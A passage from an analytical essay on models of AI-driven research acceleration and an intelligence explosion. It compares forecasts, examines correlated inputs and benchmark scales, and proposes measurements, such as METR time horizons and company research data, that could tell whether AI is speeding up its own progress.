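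| Main result | 57% chance of three years' progress in one | 26% chance of superintelligence within a year of automated coding | Infinity within six years | 9% per point, when 15% is necessary |

Much of the spread in the models' results comes from their starting points and their assumptions about compute supply. A model that starts at full automation leaves out the years when people still limit research, and a model with growing compute can reach superintelligence even if its software feedback loop dies out.

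Standard growth models also assume, though the table doesn't show it, that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible, because extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into useful separate tasks and recombine the results. The paper still says automated research will probably produce an explosion. But the middle run above depends heavily on the assumption, because the equivalent of AI labour grows more than 30-billion-fold in a year while q stays at 0.3.

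### Medians, linked inputs and speed-ups

The people who build a model may not believe its median result. Lifland moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of data. His adjusted 80% range ran from 2027 to 2085. One reader complained to the AI Futures Project about a delay from 2027 to 2031. Kokotajlo had already told another reader that his own estimate had moved from 2027 to about 2029, because he and Lifland prefer different settings.

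The median case can also hide the outcome that matters most. In the AI Futures Model, research taste alone produces no acceleration in the median case, but it does in more than a third of the simulations. Since August 2026, the group has conditioned its dates on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, so they are too early as plain forecasts if governments or companies slow development.

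Inputs that look separate may depend on each other. In Davidson and Houlden's model, q is λ times labour's weight, and r is q divided by the difficulty exponent β. They draw q and r independently, even though r depends on q, because they argue that the evidence is about r itself, as a ratio of growth rates. If q is high, β must also be high for r to fit that evidence.

The defence is sound, and drawing q and β independently can be much worse. The ranges imply a β between 0.04 and 1.5. Independent draws from the full ranges of q and β would give values of r from 0.1 to 14, instead of 0.4 to 3.6, and many runs would contradict the historical record.

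Their simulation leaves out other links. If early AI systems use up the easy improvements, full automation will bring a smaller initial speed-up, a lower r and a nearer ceiling together. The AI Futures Model links how fast AI improves at coding to how fast its taste improves. As a result, among simulations with very capable coding AI by 2027, 35% have successive doublings that shorten at least as fast as in the *AI 2027* model, compared with 17% of all simulations. Ignoring such links usually makes extreme outcomes look too rare. If two favourable conditions each have a 20% chance, both occur 4% of the time when they are independent, but 20% when they always occur together.

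A speed-up means little without a duration and a statement of what goes faster. The middle run above could support all of these descriptions:

- Software progress peaks at 11 times its old pace, after nearly five months.
- Over the first year, it averages 9 times its old pace.
- By the end of that year, it has dropped to about 5 times.
- Overall AI progress in the year is 4.4 times as fast as before.

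The last figure is about half of the second because hardware, which contributed half of past progress, does not grow. If compute kept growing at its old rate, it would add another half year of progress, for a total of 4.9 years. A tenfold speed-up that lasts a month adds only nine months of extra progress, so readers can mistake a brief burst for a lasting change if a forecast gives only the peak.

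## Testing the models against the record

The models differ mostly in their predictions for future years, but their assumptions can be checked against existing data. If a technology improves at a steady rate, the logarithm of its performance rises in a straight line. If the rate depends on human effort and spending, progress speeds up when companies expand quickly and slows when they stop. If AI's own contribution sets the rate, the rate can keep rising even while staff and computing power stay the same.

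Spending and AI's contribution to research have grown together. Suppose a company's spending triples in a year and its AI progress becomes twice as fast. One modeller attributes the speedup to the spending, and another attributes it to better AI. The table gives the pace each would predict for the following year, as a multiple of the original pace.

| What sets the pace | Pace now | Next year, if spending triples again | Next year, if spending stays flat |
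|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Better AI | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Only a year of flat spending would settle the disagreement, and the AI industry hasn't had one recently. GovAI warns that estimates of the returns ratio r are probably biased upwards, because they count gains made possible by growing compute as software progress.

Spending also depends partly on AI itself, since better products bring in money for more computers. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. But much of this acceleration comes from adding companies together. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold. If one company starts 20 times as large as another, and the larger grows at a steady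 3.5-fold a year and the smaller at a steady 10-fold, their total grows 3.8-fold in the first year, then 4.3-fold, 5.4-fold and 7-fold in the next three.

### Two forecasts that have come due

Hall expected in 2013 that $1,000 would buy 10^14 operations a second in 2026. Epoch AI's figures for chip spending, performance per dollar and total stock imply that an AI chip as powerful as an Nvidia H100, which performs about 10^15 operations a second, cost roughly $18,000 in 2025. So $1,000 bought about 5 × 10^13 operations a second that year, and would buy 8 × 10^13 in 2026 if performance per dollar kept growing 49% a year.

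That is close for a forecast made 13 years ahead, but how close depends on what counts as an operation. The estimate uses the 16-bit numbers common in AI. An H100 is about 15 times slower with 32-bit numbers, and by that measure Hall's forecast was too optimistic by a factor of nearly 20. The estimate also covers only the chip, not the rest of the computer.

Solomonoff expected 10,000 brain-equivalent machines to cost $100 million by 2025. At the 2025 chip price, they cost $18 million if a brain needs 10^14 operations a second and $180 million if it needs 10^15. His forecast falls between the two, but only because two very large errors nearly cancelled out:

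- **The starting price was far too low.** Working backwards from $1,000 in 2026 along Hall's price curve, a machine with 10^14 operations a second would have cost about $270 billion in 1985. Solomonoff guessed $10 million.
- **The price fell far faster than he assumed.** Halving every four years makes computation about 1,000 times cheaper in forty years. On Hall's curve, extended at its 2011 rate, it became about 170 million times cheaper.

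Solomonoff's explosion is harder to test. With a budget of $10 million a year from 2025, his equations reach infinity in 2036, and the halving time for prices falls only from 4 years to 3.3 by the end of 2026. The industry spent $196 billion on AI chips in 2025. If 1% of that had bought working AI researchers, each needing 10^15 operations a second, his equations would have reached infinity around the middle of 2026. Instead, chip prices are falling at about the same rate as over the past nine years.

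The hardware arrived without the AI researchers that were supposed to run on it. Solomonoff had allowed for this, since he considered a general theory of problem solving the critical bottleneck and thought it could take from 1 to 50 years to develop. The transcriber of his essay adds up his intervals and puts the final milestone, machines far more capable than the whole computer science community, between 2022 and 2076.

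Solomonoff allowed about ten years to get from one human-level machine to 10,000, which now looks much too long. GovAI estimates that OpenAI alone can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, enough for roughly 20 million AI researchers if each uses 500,000 tokens per working day. A developer with an expert-level AI that cost no more to run than today's systems could skip those ten years. Today's systems are not yet at expert level. They complete research tasks that take experts hours or days, but GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve.

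### How the scale changes the curve

Prices at least have a natural unit. AI capability has none, so the same progress can look steady or explosive. Imagine an AI whose chance of getting through an hour of work without a fatal mistake rises by three percentage points a year:

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting through an hour | 90% | 93% | 96% | 99% |
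| Length of task it completes half the time | 6.6 hours | 9.6 hours | 17 hours | 69 hours |

The values in the top row follow a straight line, while those in the bottom row grow by 45%, then 78%, then fourfold. Accelerating task length is therefore weak evidence that research is accelerating, unless something else speeds up too.

Other scales hide progress because scores cannot exceed 100%. A model that halves its errors every year might go from 80% to 90%, 95% and 97.5%. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, reports that yearly gains on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. He takes this as evidence of diminishing returns and against an intelligence explosion, but steady halving of errors would also produce shrinking gains.

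The newsletter Understanding AI describes MMLU as saturated, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder replacement, the best score rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 44.7% with Google's Gemini 3.1. El Louadi's figures are good evidence that MMLU stopped being useful, but little evidence of whether AI progress slowed.

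### Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids saturation by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty. In September 2026 Epoch AI put the trend at about 14 points a year since September 2024. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a tenfold improvement in software adds 15 points, so 14 points a year is equivalent to making software about 8.6 times as efficient every year. A straight line on the index therefore corresponds to exponential growth in software efficiency, and an upward bend would correspond to faster-than-exponential growth.

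Epoch AI reported on 11 November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched that score later that month. A five-point gain would take about four months at the earlier trend, but GPT-6 Astra had come out only in September. A fluke is less likely because two companies reached the same level, but larger training runs could still explain a single jump. A point near 170 also may not represent as much extra ability as a point near 130.

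There is better evidence of an earlier acceleration. Epoch AI found that several capability measures clearly began rising faster around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024, though mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) attributes the faster pace to companies moving spending into reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), which would explain the acceleration without AI having improved itself. It predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizeable share of compute.

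Anthropic's results don't show this slowdown so far. METR calculated its 1.9-fold speed-up against a period starting in March 2024, which already included most of the reasoning-model boom. The speed-up across all developers was smaller, at 1.4-fold. Bot Mutiny reports METR's suggestions that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

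The trend line may have become steeper, or it may have jumped once when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models. With a trend of 15 points a year, a single jump of 7 points gives a total gain of 22 points after one year, and a slope 1.5 times as steep gives 22.5, a difference too small for any benchmark to detect. After two years, the jump gives 37 points and the steeper slope gives 45. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump, but says the unreleased ones rule it out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits well. On that reading, progress accelerated, but by less than METR's main estimate.

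### Time horizons and the tasks behind them

METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time, has a unit anyone can understand. It still depends on the choice of tasks. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) replaced a set of 170 tasks with one of 228 and measured 14 of the 33 models again:

| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
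| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Growth gets faster in later periods with either set of tasks, so the new tasks did not create the acceleration. But they shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, because they lowered older models' horizons and raised newer models' horizons. GPT-4's horizon fell by 57% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, although neither model had changed. For the period since 2024, switching to the new tasks raises estimated growth from tenfold to 17-fold a year.

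Long tasks are the weakest part of the scale. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks estimated to take at least eight hours, and estimated the rest. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound is 12.5 times the lower, a gap equal to 16 months of progress if the horizon doubles every 131 days. An interval this wide makes it impossible to distinguish a model that reached its predicted horizon half a year early from one that reached it on schedule.

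Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but AI models were weaker where the work required judgement. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and AI models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models of self-improvement depend on AI doing whole research jobs, so these weaknesses are a good reason not to treat the time horizon as a measure of research ability.

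Data from inside companies point the same way. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time in real work, its time horizon, with the horizon predicted from benchmark scores. The predicted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would only mean a delay of about five doublings, or 1.8 years at 131 days each. More seriously, Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend from June to October. Four months is a short period, though, and the benchmark horizons were converted from index scores, not measured directly.

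### Faster research inside the companies

Measuring research speed directly avoids benchmarks but relies on people's impressions. In a METR survey in May, technical workers' median estimates were that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 and their speed by 3. They put the value multiplier at 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. The gain above 1 therefore more than tripled in the first year, but they expected it to grow by only half in the second. How much acceleration the survey appears to show depends on whether one uses speed or value, and past estimates or the forecast.

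Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra explains that the company crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI rather than extra compute could plausibly be the cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, while the company said in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that July's models had already crossed an early warning threshold. These disagreements are partly about the baseline, because comparing today's pace with the years before reasoning models gives a larger speed-up than starting the comparison in 2024.

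METR's finding also allowed a rare test of the AI Futures Model against new evidence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that if progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of reaching that pace by November.

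They then kept only the simulated runs that matched the new figure. In those runs, the median arrival date for an AI that a company would prefer to its whole human research team is February 2027. The predicted date moved later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May. Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier forecast had given such an AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

If METR's central estimate is right, the model's forecast was too slow. But METR wouldn't have been surprised by a total speed-up of only 1.3, which would put AI's contribution at 1.24. Keeping only the runs that match 1.7, as if that figure were exact, makes the new forecast look more certain than the measurement it is based on. The new forecast also relies on the few runs that pass this filter, from a model that had just performed badly.

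### Measurements that would settle more

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) splits the feedback into three links to find out where it is strong. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more research effort, and more effort produces better AI. METR's evidence strengthened his belief in the first link greatly and in the second only slightly. He thinks a twofold speed-up without a compute bottleneck rules out the most pessimistic views of how well labour can replace compute.

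The earlier formula partly supports him. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, it limits the speed-up of software progress to a factor of 2, below the 2.5 to 3 that Cotra thinks Anthropic may have needed. But the limit applies only if research compute stays on its old path, which Tadepalli disputes. Outsiders would need Anthropic's compute figures to tell whether labour replaced compute or grew alongside it.

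These measurements would help most:

| Measurement | Result if spending drives progress | Result if AI drives progress | Who can collect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research speed when some teams keep last year's AI | Nearly the same in all teams | Much slower in those teams | AI companies, or METR with their cooperation |
| Software progress per unit of research compute | Flat or falling | Rising | AI companies |
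| Pace of progress after spending levels off | Slows down | Holds up or rises | Epoch AI, from public scores and chip sales |
| Extra research output per point on the capability index | Close to zero | Large and rising | AI companies, with outside economists |

The test in the top row could produce a result within months because it doesn't require a company to stop growing. In its randomised trials, METR found that developers increasingly avoided tasks they would have to do without AI. The later trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most and probably underestimated AI's effect. Giving some teams an older model instead of none might reduce this problem.

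Measuring progress per unit of compute requires only good records, but a rise could also come from hiring better people or from one lucky discovery, so a company would have to report its staff and AI use as well. GovAI wants governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Current rules either cover internal AI research poorly or don't specify which figures to report.

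Testing the models by waiting for full automation would be slow. With GovAI's central values, software efficiency doubles in the first 4.5 months after automation, again in the next 3.4 months, and again in the next 2.6. The three doublings take 10.5 months, compared with 13.5 at a steady rate. Current measurements are so noisy that outsiders might need most of a year to be sure that progress was accelerating, and by then software would be eight times as efficient.

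Anthropic showed METR some of the necessary data, then redacted it to avoid helping other developers. Publishing it might not settle the question. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine them.
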